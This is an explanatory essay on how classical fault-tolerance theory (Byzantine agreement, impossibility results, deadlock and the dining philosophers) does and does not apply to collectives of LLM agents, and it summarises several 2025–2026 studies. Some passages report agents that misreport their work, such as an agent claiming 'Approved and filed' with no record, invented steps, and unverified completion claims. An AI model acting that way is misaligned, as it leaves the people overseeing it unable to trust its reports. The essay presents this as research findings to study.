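# What distributed-systems fault tolerance can and cannot teach about failures in LLM agent collectives

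## Faults in distributed systems and in collectives of language-model agents

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a common task and coordinate by sending messages over a network, such as the servers behind a web shop or the flight computers of an airliner. Fault tolerance is the branch of computer science that studies how such a system can keep working when some of its parts fail, and engineers have worked on it for about half a century. Since about 2023, software developers have also built similar systems out of large language models. An *LLM agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as tool calls and messages, step by step. An *agent collective* consists of several LLM agents that exchange messages or share resources while working on a task. Collectives fail often, and some of their failures resemble those of server clusters. For example,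 agents overwrite one another's files or wait for replies that never come. It is less clear how much of the older theory applies to them.

Engineers call a defect or wrong behaviour in one component a *fault*, and they call it a *failure* when the whole system does not do its job. A dead hard disk is a fault, but it causes no failure if another disk holds the same data and takes over.

A serious fault on a single computer usually stops everything at once, and somebody notices. In a distributed system, one machine can stop while the others keep running with no sign that it has failed. Suppose a web shop's order server asks a payment server to charge a customer's card and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the payment server may have crashed, either before charging the card or after charging it but before answering. The order server has the same information in every case, though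 the right next step differs. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* that this *partial failure*, along with concurrency (several things happening at once), sets distributed systems apart from programs on one machine. Designers who tried to hide the difference by making remote components look like local ones built systems that were not robust.

### Kinds of fault

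Distributed-systems theory sorts faults by how badly a component can behave. The mildest is the *crash fault*, in which a component stops responding but never sends anything wrong, as when a server loses power. In an *omission fault*, a component keeps running but loses some messages, like a mail server that drops whatever arrives while its queue is full. In a *timing fault*, a component gives a correct answer at the wrong moment, such as an altitude reading that reaches the autopilot two seconds late. The most severe is the *Byzantine fault*, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send false or contradictory messages. A broken clock that reports noon to one computer and one o'clock to another has a Byzantine fault. Protecting against severe faults generally requires more machines and more messages than protecting against mild ones, so a designer has to decide early which faults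 to expect.

A system's guarantees to its users are of two kinds. *Safety* means that nothing bad ever happens, such as a bank paying out the same money twice. *Liveness* means that something good eventually happens, such as every withdrawal request getting an answer. Designers need both because a system could meet every safety guarantee by doing nothing.

Liveness can fail even when every component works. In a *deadlock*, components wait for one another in a circle, so none can proceed. For example, two programs will wait forever if each holds a file the other needs. In a *livelock*, components keep responding to one another but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside to the same side. A livelock is harder to spot than a deadlock because the components are still active.

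Three more terms concern agreement. *Consensus* means that all correct components permanently settle on one value, as when the machines that hold parts of a database all keep a transaction or all discard it. A *quorum* is a set of components large enough that its agreement binds the system. Any three of five database copies can form a quorum, because any two groups of three share at least one member and so cannot settle on different values unnoticed. A *failure detector* gives components a list of others suspected to have failed. A common type adds a server to the list after ten seconds without a signal from it.

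### Agreement when some components send false messages

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, asked how many processors are needed to reach agreement when some of them may have Byzantine faults. Each processor has a private value, such as its clock reading. The processors send messages directly to one another, the network never loses a message, and the receiver always knows who sent it. At the end, all nonfaulty processors must hold the same list of values, which must give the true value for every nonfaulty processor but may give any value for a faulty one.

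N processors can tolerate f faulty ones only if N is at least 3f+1, so tolerating one faulty processor takes four. Before Pease and colleagues showed this, engineers generally assumed that three were enough, presumably because two honest processors outnumber one faulty one. With three processors, if A and B are honest and C is faulty, C can send the value 1 to A and the value 2 to B. When A and B compare what they received, B tells A that C sent 2. A can't tell whether C sent two different values or B is misreporting what C sent. B can't tell whether A is misreporting either.

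A fourth processor, D, breaks the tie. All four send their own values in the first round of messages and relay what they heard in the second. Suppose C sends 1 to A, 2 to B and 1 to D. Each honest processor has three reports of C's value, one direct and two relayed. Two of the three are 1, so all of them record 1. If C sends three different values, no honest processor finds a majority, and all of them record a default. The general procedure needs f+1 rounds. It works because any two groups of more than (N+f)/2 processors share more than f members, so at least one shared member is honest and the two groups cannot support different values. With one fault, such a group needs three members whether there are four processors or three, so with only three it must include the faulty one.

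*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the fault class its name by retelling the result as a story about generals who besiege a city and can communicate only by messenger. More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal to guarantee that the loyal ones agree on a plan.

Digital signatures remove the limit, making agreement possible with any number of faulty processors. Pease and colleagues describe "authenticators", codes that only the originator of a value can produce and anyone can check. A faulty processor can still misstate its own value or stay silent, but it cannot alter another processor's value without exposing itself. A signature proves who sent a value but gives no evidence that the value is right.

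Two assumptions in this work matter for LLM agents. The first is that "nonfaulty processors always communicate honestly", so a processor is either faulty or entirely reliable. The second is that someone can specify f, the maximum number of faulty processors, in advance. The theorem involves no probabilities, but an engineer who builds four machines to survive one fault is relying on two not failing together. That is reasonable when faults are independent. It is much less safe under *correlated failure*, when components fail together more often than independent chance would predict. Several agents running on the same model are an obvious candidate for this kind of failure.

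### Agreement when slow and dead look the same

The other classical result concerns a much milder fault. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that processes on an *asynchronous* network ever reach consensus if even one of them may crash. An asynchronous network has no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a process may run. The result holds even when no process sends false messages and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

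The reason is that no process can tell whether another has died or is merely very slow. The proof uses this to construct a run in which no process ever decides. A state of the system is undecided if both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still possible. Some starting state must be undecided. Suppose the starting values always fixed the outcome. Some starting values lead to 0 and others to 1, so changing one process's value at a time must eventually produce two starting states that differ only in one process's value but lead to different outcomes. If that process crashes before it does anything, the remaining processes have identical information in both cases and must decide the same way, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, and for any waiting message, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the system undecided. Repeating this forever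 delivers every message, but no process ever decides, even if none crashes.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of consensus, but databases still reach it routinely. Designers usually preserve safety under all circumstances and accept that liveness depends on the network behaving reasonably for a while. They assume some limit on delays, or add a failure detector that guesses from time-outs which processes have failed. Fischer and colleagues also mention a weaker goal, termination with probability 1, which protocols can reach by having processes flip coins.

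LLM agents make random choices, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them. But their randomness helps less than it might seem to, because a randomised protocol makes random choices at chosen points with known probabilities, while a language model's randomness enters everywhere, with probabilities nobody has specified. It also remains hard to tell whether an agent that has been silent for ten minutes is running a long test or has stalled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Lead agents routinely submitted their final result while requests to other agents were still open, and did so more often in larger teams. The software connecting the agents could not distinguish a pending request from a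 deadlock.

### How an agent collective works

Most collectives have an *orchestrator*, an agent or an ordinary program that splits the task and assigns the pieces. The other agents have roles, which are defined mainly by their prompts. For example, the developer writes one prompt for a programmer and another for a reviewer, and the same model is often used for both. Work moves by *handoff*, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Agents may also read and write shared files. The collective's *topology* is the pattern of who sends messages to whom.

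ChatDev, an early and much-studied collective, imitates a software company, with agents in the roles of chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. Work passes through design, coding and testing, and at each step two agents talk until one declares the step finished. HyperAgent, which repairs existing software, is organized more like a server farm. A planner puts subtasks into queues, and several copies of each specialist agent process them in parallel.

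Long chains of handoffs are fragile because every stage must succeed. If each of n stages succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ, so ten stages at 95% give about 60%. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses this formula but notes that independence is unrealistic, since later agents build on earlier agents' output and can amplify a mistake.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, a paper from a group at Princeton, make the comparison with distributed systems explicit. They name four shared properties:

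- *Independence*: each agent has its own local context and sees only part of the overall state, as a networked computer has its own memory.
- *Communication*: agents exchange messages instead of sharing their state directly.
- *Concurrency*: agents work at the same time, so they may act on stale information or overwrite one another's work.
- *Fallibility*: agents invent facts, stall or produce wrong output, where computers crash or return corrupted results.

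The group tested some of the comparison's predictions on teams of coding agents. They also say where the comparison is inexact. Agents write to one another in natural language, which can be ambiguous, while computers use protocols with fixed meanings. Classical fault models usually assume well-defined kinds of failure, whereas a language model's failures concern meaning and are probabilistic.

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives a similar list, drawn from practice. Meiklejohn, who had spent years working on distributed databases, watched two coding agents each create a database change numbered 267, with different contents but the same file name. One file silently replaced the other. Database engineers have called this a lost update since the 1970s. Other familiar faults on the list are crashes, as when an agent reaches the limit of its context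 window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and stops mid-task, and network partitions, as when a rate limit cuts some agents off from the rest.

Meiklejohn calls every agent "a potential Byzantine actor every time it responds". This description seems fair, but it rules out the main tool for dealing with Byzantine faults, which requires at least 3f+1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones. If every agent may be faulty at any moment, f can equal the total number of agents, and the requirement can't be met. Counting faulty components can also miss failures, because a system can fail when f is zero. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to research on accidents that arise from the interaction of components that all work as designed.

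### The MAST inventory

Looking at how collectives actually fail is a better test than drawing analogies. The usual starting point is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed mainly at Berkeley and presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers 1,642 traces (complete records of a run) from seven frameworks for building collectives, including ChatDev and HyperAgent. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general office-style work. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework and the benchmark.

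Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and derived failure categories from them. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, argued over the differences and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure comes from rounds that covered only 15 traces in all, though it is often quoted as if it covered the whole dataset. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked.

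The result is 14 failure modes in three groups. In the latest revision of the paper, system design issues account for 44.2% of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%. Earlier revisions give different percentages. Cemri and colleagues do not compare their modes with the classical fault classes, but most of the modes are fairly easy to assign to one.

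| Failure mode | Group | Share | Nearest classical concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Design | 15.7% | Duplicate execution; livelock if it never ends |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Design | 12.4% | Loss of liveness |
| Premature termination | Verification | 6.2% | Deciding before a quorum has reported |
| Loss of conversation history | Design | 2.8% | Crash with loss of memory |
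| Conversation reset | Misalignment | 2.2% | Restart from an old state |
| Ignored other agent's input | Misalignment | 1.9% | Omission fault at the receiver |
| Information withholding | Misalignment | 0.85% | Omission fault at the sender |
| Incorrect verification | Verification | 9.1% | In part: an error check that gives wrong results |
| No or incomplete verification | Verification | 8.2% | In part: a missing error check |
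| Reasoning-action mismatch | Misalignment | 13.2% | None, except "Byzantine" |
| Disobey task specification | Design | 11.8% | None, except "Byzantine" |
| Task derailment | Misalignment | 7.4% | None, except "Byzantine" |
| Fail to ask for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | None |
| Disobey role specification | Design | 1.5% | None, except "Byzantine" |

On this reading, seven modes, with about 42% of the recorded failures, have a fairly clear classical counterpart. Five modes, with about 41%, have no useful counterpart. An agent that drifts off its task can be called Byzantine, since the term covers any behaviour, but the only remedy this suggests is to outvote the agent. Failing to ask for clarification does not arise among machines whose messages have one fixed meaning. The two verification modes have a partial counterpart. Classical systems check for errors all the time, but they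 check things like whether a message arrived intact, which a program can do without understanding the message. In one of the ChatDev runs, the agents produced a chess program that passed review because it compiled, though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

These shares should be read with caution because they measure how often a behaviour occurs, not how much damage it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents on newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of the failed runs but also in 59% of the successful ones, so some repetition may be ordinary exploration. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of the failed runs and only 14% of the successful ones. If that pattern is general, step repetition, the largest category with a classical counterpart, is among the less harmful, and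 much of the damage comes from errors in checks that need judgement. A correct answer can also hide failures. In some of the runs Jang and Kim (2026) report in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, the agents ignored their roles and one another's messages, but the final answer was still correct because a single model could solve the problem alone.

The models are also several generations behind those of late 2026. Most of the MAST traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some from GPT-4 and small open models. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models would not be enough, and they have some evidence. In ChatDev, a product-officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief-executive agent's consent. Giving the chief-executive agent the last word raised the success rate by 9.4% with the model unchanged, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised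 it by 15.6%. Shekkizhar and colleagues collected newer traces, in which agents still query one another in endless loops or declare a document missing when another agent has it. Their study identifies failures but does not measure how often they occur, so we cannot tell from it how the MAST percentages have changed.

### Stochastic, persuadable, able to misreport

LLM agents differ from the components of classical theory in three ways that no entry in the table quite captures.

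LLM agents are *stochastic*, meaning the same agent may act differently when given the same input again. A standard way to catch a faulty computer is to run the same program on several machines and compare the results, which works because correct machines give identical results. But two LLM agents can write different programs that are both correct, or make the same mistake in different words, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence of a fault.

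LLM agents are also persuadable. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues, a false message can mislead an honest processor about another processor's value but can never change its own. An LLM agent that starts with the right answer may give it up because another agent argues well, or merely because the others disagree. MAST includes a failure mode for ignoring other agents' input but none for following it too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared. It classifies the case as communication breakdown, together with lost and withheld information, although here the messages arrived and caused the failure.

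Finally, agents can *misreport* what they did. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent collectives, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, which makes them *silent failures*. Byzantine fault tolerance allows for false messages, but it assumes that they come only from a limited number of faulty components and that the rest can be trusted completely. An LLM agent, however, may report nine steps accurately and invent the tenth. In one contract negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent told its lead "Approved and filed", but the lead found no approval record where it should have been.

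## Deadlock: language-model agents as dining philosophers

The standard example of deadlock comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who first set it as an exam question in 1965, with computers competing for tape drives. In the version he published in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971), five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so two neighbours can never eat at the same time.

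A simple program for each philosopher is to pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, eat, and put both down, waiting whenever a fork is in use. This fails if all five get hungry at the same moment and each picks up the left fork, because no forks remain on the table. If the philosophers are numbered 0 to 4 and the fork on each one's left has the same number, philosopher 0 waits for fork 1, philosopher 1 for fork 2, and so on up to philosopher 4, who waits for fork 0. Nobody puts a fork down before eating, so all five wait forever.

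### The four conditions

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it. The cures in the table come from Havender, who had described how IBM's OS/360 operating system handled deadlock.

| Condition | At the table | Cure that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one philosopher can hold a fork | None that works for every resource |
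| Hold and wait | Philosophers keep one fork while waiting for the other | Take both forks at once or neither |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a fork from someone else | Put down the first fork if the second is in use |
| Circular wait | Each philosopher waits for the next, all the way round | Number the forks and always take the lower number first |

Mutual exclusion usually cannot be eliminated, because two programs can share a file only if neither is changing it. The other ways to prevent deadlock have drawbacks. A program that must request all its resources at once may hold some that it will not need for hours. Giving up a resource partway through a task is practical only if the program can save its work and resume later.

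Often the simplest way to prevent deadlock is to number the resources and have every task take the lowest-numbered one it needs first. Philosophers 0 to 3 still start with the left fork, but philosopher 4 has forks 4 and 0 and must start with fork 0, on the right. If everyone gets hungry at once, philosophers 0 and 4 compete for fork 0, and the loser holds nothing. No one takes fork 4 first, so philosopher 3 can pick it up and eat. The rule works for any number of resources. In a circular wait, every task would hold a lower-numbered resource than the one it was waiting for, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and also return to the first number, which is impossible.

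A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. Coffman and colleagues describe how an operating system can keep a graph of which resources its tasks hold and request. If there is only one copy of each resource, a loop in the graph means a deadlock. The system can then abort a task to free the resources it holds. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating LLM agents, applies the same idea to plans with explicit steps in which one agent waits for another. The software searches these waits for a loop at every time step. If it finds one, a coordinator makes a new plan.

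Preventing deadlock does not ensure that every philosopher eats. In Dijkstra's own solution, a philosopher picks up forks only when neither neighbour is eating. A philosopher can therefore starve if the two neighbours take turns so that at least one of them is always eating.

### Language models at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) used LLM agents as the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent can grab its left or right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two adjacent forks are free. An agent that gets both forks eats for one step, then automatically puts them down and is hungry again. The standard prompt describes the puzzle and tells the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly.

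In simultaneous mode, all agents choose at once from the same view of the table. If two grab the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it. In sequential mode, agents act one at a time, and each sees the results of earlier moves. A run lasts at most 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock if every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork, or if no agent makes progress for a set number of steps.

| Model (five philosophers, no messages) | Runs per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
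|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than a program that chose its actions at random. The difference is clear for four of the five models, but for GPT-5.2 it could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 47% and the random program's runs from 5% to 30%. However, the random program managed only 0.30 meals per step, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok managed about 0.45 and ate quite efficiently until they deadlocked.

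They got stuck because agents running the same model tend to reason alike. In one run with three GPT-5.2 philosophers, each saw two free forks and took the right one, and the deadlock ended the run. One of them explained, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first." The classical cure does use a consistent order, but it is an order of the forks themselves, which forces at least one philosopher to start with the left fork. Having everyone start on the right repeats the fault in Dijkstra's faulty program, where everyone starts on the left.

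### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. The following results are all for simultaneous mode.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
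| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Prompt: predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing ("symmetry-breaking") | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt: even numbers start right, odd numbers left ("resource-ordering") | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

A result of 0% in only 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, but the drop from 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

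A single round of messages did not help Gemini, and GPT-5.2 deadlocked more often with messages (65%) than without (25%). In the GPT-5.2 runs, messages reached the neighbours one step late, after the sender had moved, and the agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time. Several rounds of discussion before anyone moves give the agents a chance to settle on different roles, but require four to five times as many model calls. Memory does not give them that chance, because if the table has looked the same from every seat so far, the agents all remember the same thing.

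The resource-ordering prompt is a variant of Havender's numbering. With five philosophers, two pairs of neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the loser of each pair holds no fork, so the circular wait needed for deadlock cannot form. The agents seem to have followed the rule exactly, because the number of meals per step was identical in all 20 runs. The prompt removed the deadlock, but the outcome was unfair. Because the lower-numbered philosopher wins every tie, the rule determines the whole run, and the meals can be worked out by hand. Over 30 steps, three philosophers eat ten, six and six times, and the other two never eat. These counts exactly reproduce the throughput and fairness scores in *DPBench*.

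Larger groups deadlock less often here because of the round table. A circular wait there requires every philosopher to hold one fork at the same moment, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at a smaller size, deadlocking in 95% of runs with three philosophers. Perfectly identical agents would deadlock at any size, so Gemini's drop from 90% to 10% also shows that its agents do not always act alike. Adding agents does not generally make deadlock rarer, since two agents that each hold a file the other needs are stuck regardless of how many other agents there are.

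### Waiting without a circle

Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of the sequential runs, although its agents could see each other's moves. According to the logs, the problem was different from Dijkstra's. About 36% of Claude's actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and in the runs that timed out, the agents alternated between waiting and trying to grab forks they could not get. No philosopher ever held two forks, and none released one. Grok 4.1 did the same less often. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that Claude and Grok tend strongly to wait by default, and that a prompt discouraging this would probably help, but they did not test it.

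A deadlock detector that relies on a search for loops like the one in *SyncPlan* can miss a stall, because an agent that simply waits does not name who it is waiting for. A time-out would catch the stall but could also raise false alarms.

The same two researchers tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026). The agents acted in turn, in an order shuffled each round, and the prompt included a warning that everyone holding one fork means deadlock. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Newer models thus still deadlock even when they take turns, though these rates are not directly comparable with those in *DPBench*, because runs had only five rounds and eating was a separate action.

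Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller open model, deadlocked in only 17% of its runs, but its philosophers ate no meals. It still averaged a score of 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the scoring formula gives a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. This is safety without liveness, and a developer who monitored only the deadlock rate would mistake it for success.

### Randomness as a remedy

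Symmetry is also the obstacle in the classical theory. Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin showed in 1981 that no deterministic program can solve the dining philosophers problem if all philosophers run the same program, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. If the philosophers take turns, one step each, they are all in the same state again after every full round. If one were eating, all would be, which is impossible.

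Their solution was to have each philosopher flip a coin to decide which fork to pick up first. If the second fork is in use, the philosopher puts the first one down and flips again. Sooner or later two neighbours get different flips, and with probability 1 somebody eventually eats.

So the randomness that makes LLM agents hard to check against one another is useful here, but only if it affects what the agents do. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some chance to the choice of each word, and Gemini still deadlocked in 90% of runs. Likewise, the three GPT-5.2 philosophers worded their explanations slightly differently, but all took the right fork. The random program varied its actions and deadlocked in only 13.3% of runs. Even that figure is in one sense too high, because the benchmark stops a run as soon as everyone holds one fork, and a program acting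 at random would soon have released one.

The symmetry-breaking prompt moved the randomness into the agents' actions by telling them to wait sometimes. Deadlock disappeared and the number of meals per step nearly doubled, though the agents ate more than twice as much with either of the other two prompts. Lehmann and Rabin's guarantee doesn't cover this prompt, because nobody knows how likely a language model is to wait when told to do so "sometimes". A developer who wants the guarantee can have an ordinary program make the random choices. In practice, it is usually simpler to break the symmetry with a fixed rule that uses the agents' names or numbers. Lehmann and Rabin assumed philosophers that cannot be told apart, but an orchestrator normally gives its agents such labels. Mixing different models in one group might also help, but neither study tried it.

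### Stating a rule and enforcing it

The resource-ordering prompt worked in all 20 runs, but a prompt cannot enforce the order. Coffman and colleagues distinguished between constraints built into a system, which no program can violate, and conventions that programs are expected to follow. OS/360 had both. It acquired storage and devices for each job step in a fixed order, but it relied on programs to use its locking commands correctly, and misuse could create a circular wait. A *lock manager*, a program that grants exclusive access to resources, can enforce an ordering by refusing any request that breaks it.

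LLM agents do not reliably do what they have agreed to do. After three rounds of messages, Gemini's agents did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time. If their deviations were independent, all five would do what they had announced in only about a quarter of steps. None of these runs deadlocked, but the puzzle is forgiving. A deadlock requires all five philosophers to wait in a circle, so one agent that does something unexpected will often prevent it. The benchmark also enforces mutual exclusion by rejecting any attempt to grab a fork in use. In a system without such a check, a single agent that ignores the agreement can overwrite another's work.

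Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, measured how much enforcement adds. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination protocols for 48 tasks, such as running a software pipeline or a pharmaceutical laboratory. A model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events within set limits, then searched each protocol for deadlocks and other errors. When it found an error, it returned the sequence of events that led to it, and Claude repaired the protocol. Thirty of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt and the rest within four repairs. The protocols for all nine tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, including one for the dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers. The errors came from messages between agents. In a typical case, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages, while another agent still had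 one to resend after a failed tool call.

Agents running on the smaller model GPT-5 mini then carried out the tasks in four arrangements, with 432 runs each. When the agents had only a shared chat room, 32.6% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock. Putting the checked protocol into their prompts reduced this to 21.1%. Adding a monitor that rejected any use of an undeclared lock or message channel reduced it to 8.8%. The remaining deadlocks arose when agents departed from the protocol's order of steps, which the monitor did not check.

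In the strictest arrangement, a mediating program carried out all lock and message operations for the agents, and only 4.5% of runs got stuck. However, only 44.7% met all their objectives, compared with 81.5% under the monitor and 69.7% with prompts alone. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, while agents with more freedom could find another way to finish. This limits the classical approach, because a lock manager works well for programs whose needs its designer can foresee, and people often use LLM agents because they cannot foresee what a task will require.

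### Deadlock-free by construction

Another approach is to use a language that cannot express a deadlocking protocol. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents such a language, with an implementation called ZipperGen. The developer writes one program for the whole group, in which "Planner sends the plan to Reviewer" is a single statement. A translator splits this program into one part per agent. It derives every "send" and the matching "receive" from the same statement, so no agent waits for a message that no other agent is programmed to send.

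If one agent decides whether to repeat a step, the others have to know what it decided, or they may wait for a round that never starts. ZipperGen therefore assigns each choice to one agent, and the translator adds messages that inform every other agent involved. Bollig and colleagues proved that any partial run of the resulting programs can be extended to a complete one, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

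*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that avoids deadlock without fixing the workflow in advance. When agent A sends a request to agent B and sleeps until it gets a reply, the system wakes B and cancels anything B was waiting for. Every chain of waiting agents therefore ends in one that is awake, so agents can never wait on each other in a circle. However, B may have to handle A's request before it has the reply it needed for its own work.

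These guarantees cover only the pattern of waiting. The ZipperGen proof assumes that every loop eventually ends, and it does not cover a model call that never returns or a scheduler that never gives some agent a turn. It also treats each agent's own actions as black boxes, so two agents could still deadlock if their actions used file locks that do not appear in the workflow.

The proof also doesn't cover whether the agents' work is correct. Bollig and colleagues had several models write ZipperGen workflows to evaluate an arithmetic expression, with the instruction that the whole result should be 0 if a division by zero occurred. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the checks at the first attempt and ran to the end without deadlock, but four returned −10 instead of 0 because they had set only the faulty division to 0.

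## Overwritten files and slow workers in coding teams

Locks can lead to deadlock, but they keep programs from overwriting each other's work. Coding agents risk overwriting each other's work whenever they share a repository, the collection of files that makes up a program. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how well teams of agents perform, first with the work divided in advance and then with the agents dividing it themselves.

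Each team had one to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and had to write twenty small Python functions, each in its own file with its own tests. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain, with the second building on the first, and the other eighteen were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and sixteen in the highly serial one.

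### How much faster a team can be

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much extra workers can speed up a job. If a fraction p of the job can be split among s workers and the rest cannot, the speedup is at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can be split. With five agents, the part that cannot be split still takes 10 minutes and the rest takes 90/5 = 18 minutes, so the job takes 28 minutes, a speedup of about 3.6. With unlimited agents, the speedup could not exceed 10. For the mixed and serial versions, the maximum speedups with five agents are about 1.7 and 1.2.

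Across all team sizes and versions of the job, the median speedup was 1.36 for teams with pre-assigned work and 0.88 for self-organising teams, where 0.88 means taking about 14% longer than a single agent. These medians include versions that no team could speed up much, so they can't be compared directly with the ceiling of 3.6. Even on the highly parallel version, the typical speedup with pre-assigned work was only 2.19.

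Amdahl's formula also understates how much the teams could have improved. It assumes that all other agents are idle during the serial part, but one agent can work through the chain while the others write the independent functions. If all functions took equally long, five agents could finish the mixed version in half the time one agent would need, a speedup of 2 instead of 1.7.

Self-organising teams lost much of their time to talking. They sent more messages than pre-assigned teams and had more rounds in which an agent finished nothing. In one mixed run, 45% of the replies were useless, including several in which an idle agent congratulated its teammate. The figure of 0.88 probably overstates how well self-organising teams did, because it excludes runs that still took too long after two repeats. These teams needed 91 repeats, while pre-assigned teams needed none.

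### Overwriting and starting too early

The self-organising teams ran into three kinds of conflict:

- *Simultaneous writes*: two or more agents edited the same file at the same time, and one version silently replaced the other.
- *Rewrites*: an agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- *Early starts*: an agent worked on a function before its prerequisites existed.

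In one run with Gemini, all three agents claimed the first function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for pre-assigned teams.

These conflicts occurred even though the software had safeguards. Agents had to lock a file to edit it, and could claim a function only after its prerequisites were marked as done. But a lock only keeps two agents from writing at the same instant. Once a teammate releases the file, an agent can still replace it with code composed before the teammate's version existed. The claiming rule also left a gap, because agents could still write functions they weren't yet allowed to claim. In one run with Claude, an agent announced that the code for functions 6 to 16 was written while function 5 was still open. For 13 rounds it repeated that it was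 blocked on function 5, which its own message listed as its job.

The software also counted a function as finished when the agents reported that it was, without checking the tests. The speedups are therefore based on the time until the agents reported that the job was done.

### Slow workers

Dividing work in advance avoids most of these conflicts but makes a team more vulnerable to *stragglers*, workers that take much longer than the rest. If each agent has a fixed share, everyone may have to wait for the slowest. MapReduce, Google's system for processing data on thousands of machines, deals with this by starting second copies of the last unfinished tasks and using whichever copy finishes first. Self-organising agents can do something similar by picking up work that a slow teammate has not started.

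Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than the average agent. The median gap was 2.64 seconds in pre-assigned teams and 1.42 seconds in self-organising ones. In pre-assigned teams, the gap was larger on the mixed version (3.91 seconds) than on the highly parallel one (1.73 seconds), because a delay in the chain holds up everything after it. Part of the difference between the two kinds of team may arise because an agent that only sends a short message finishes quickly, and self-organising teams had many such rounds. The smaller gap did not make up for the time self-organising teams lost elsewhere.

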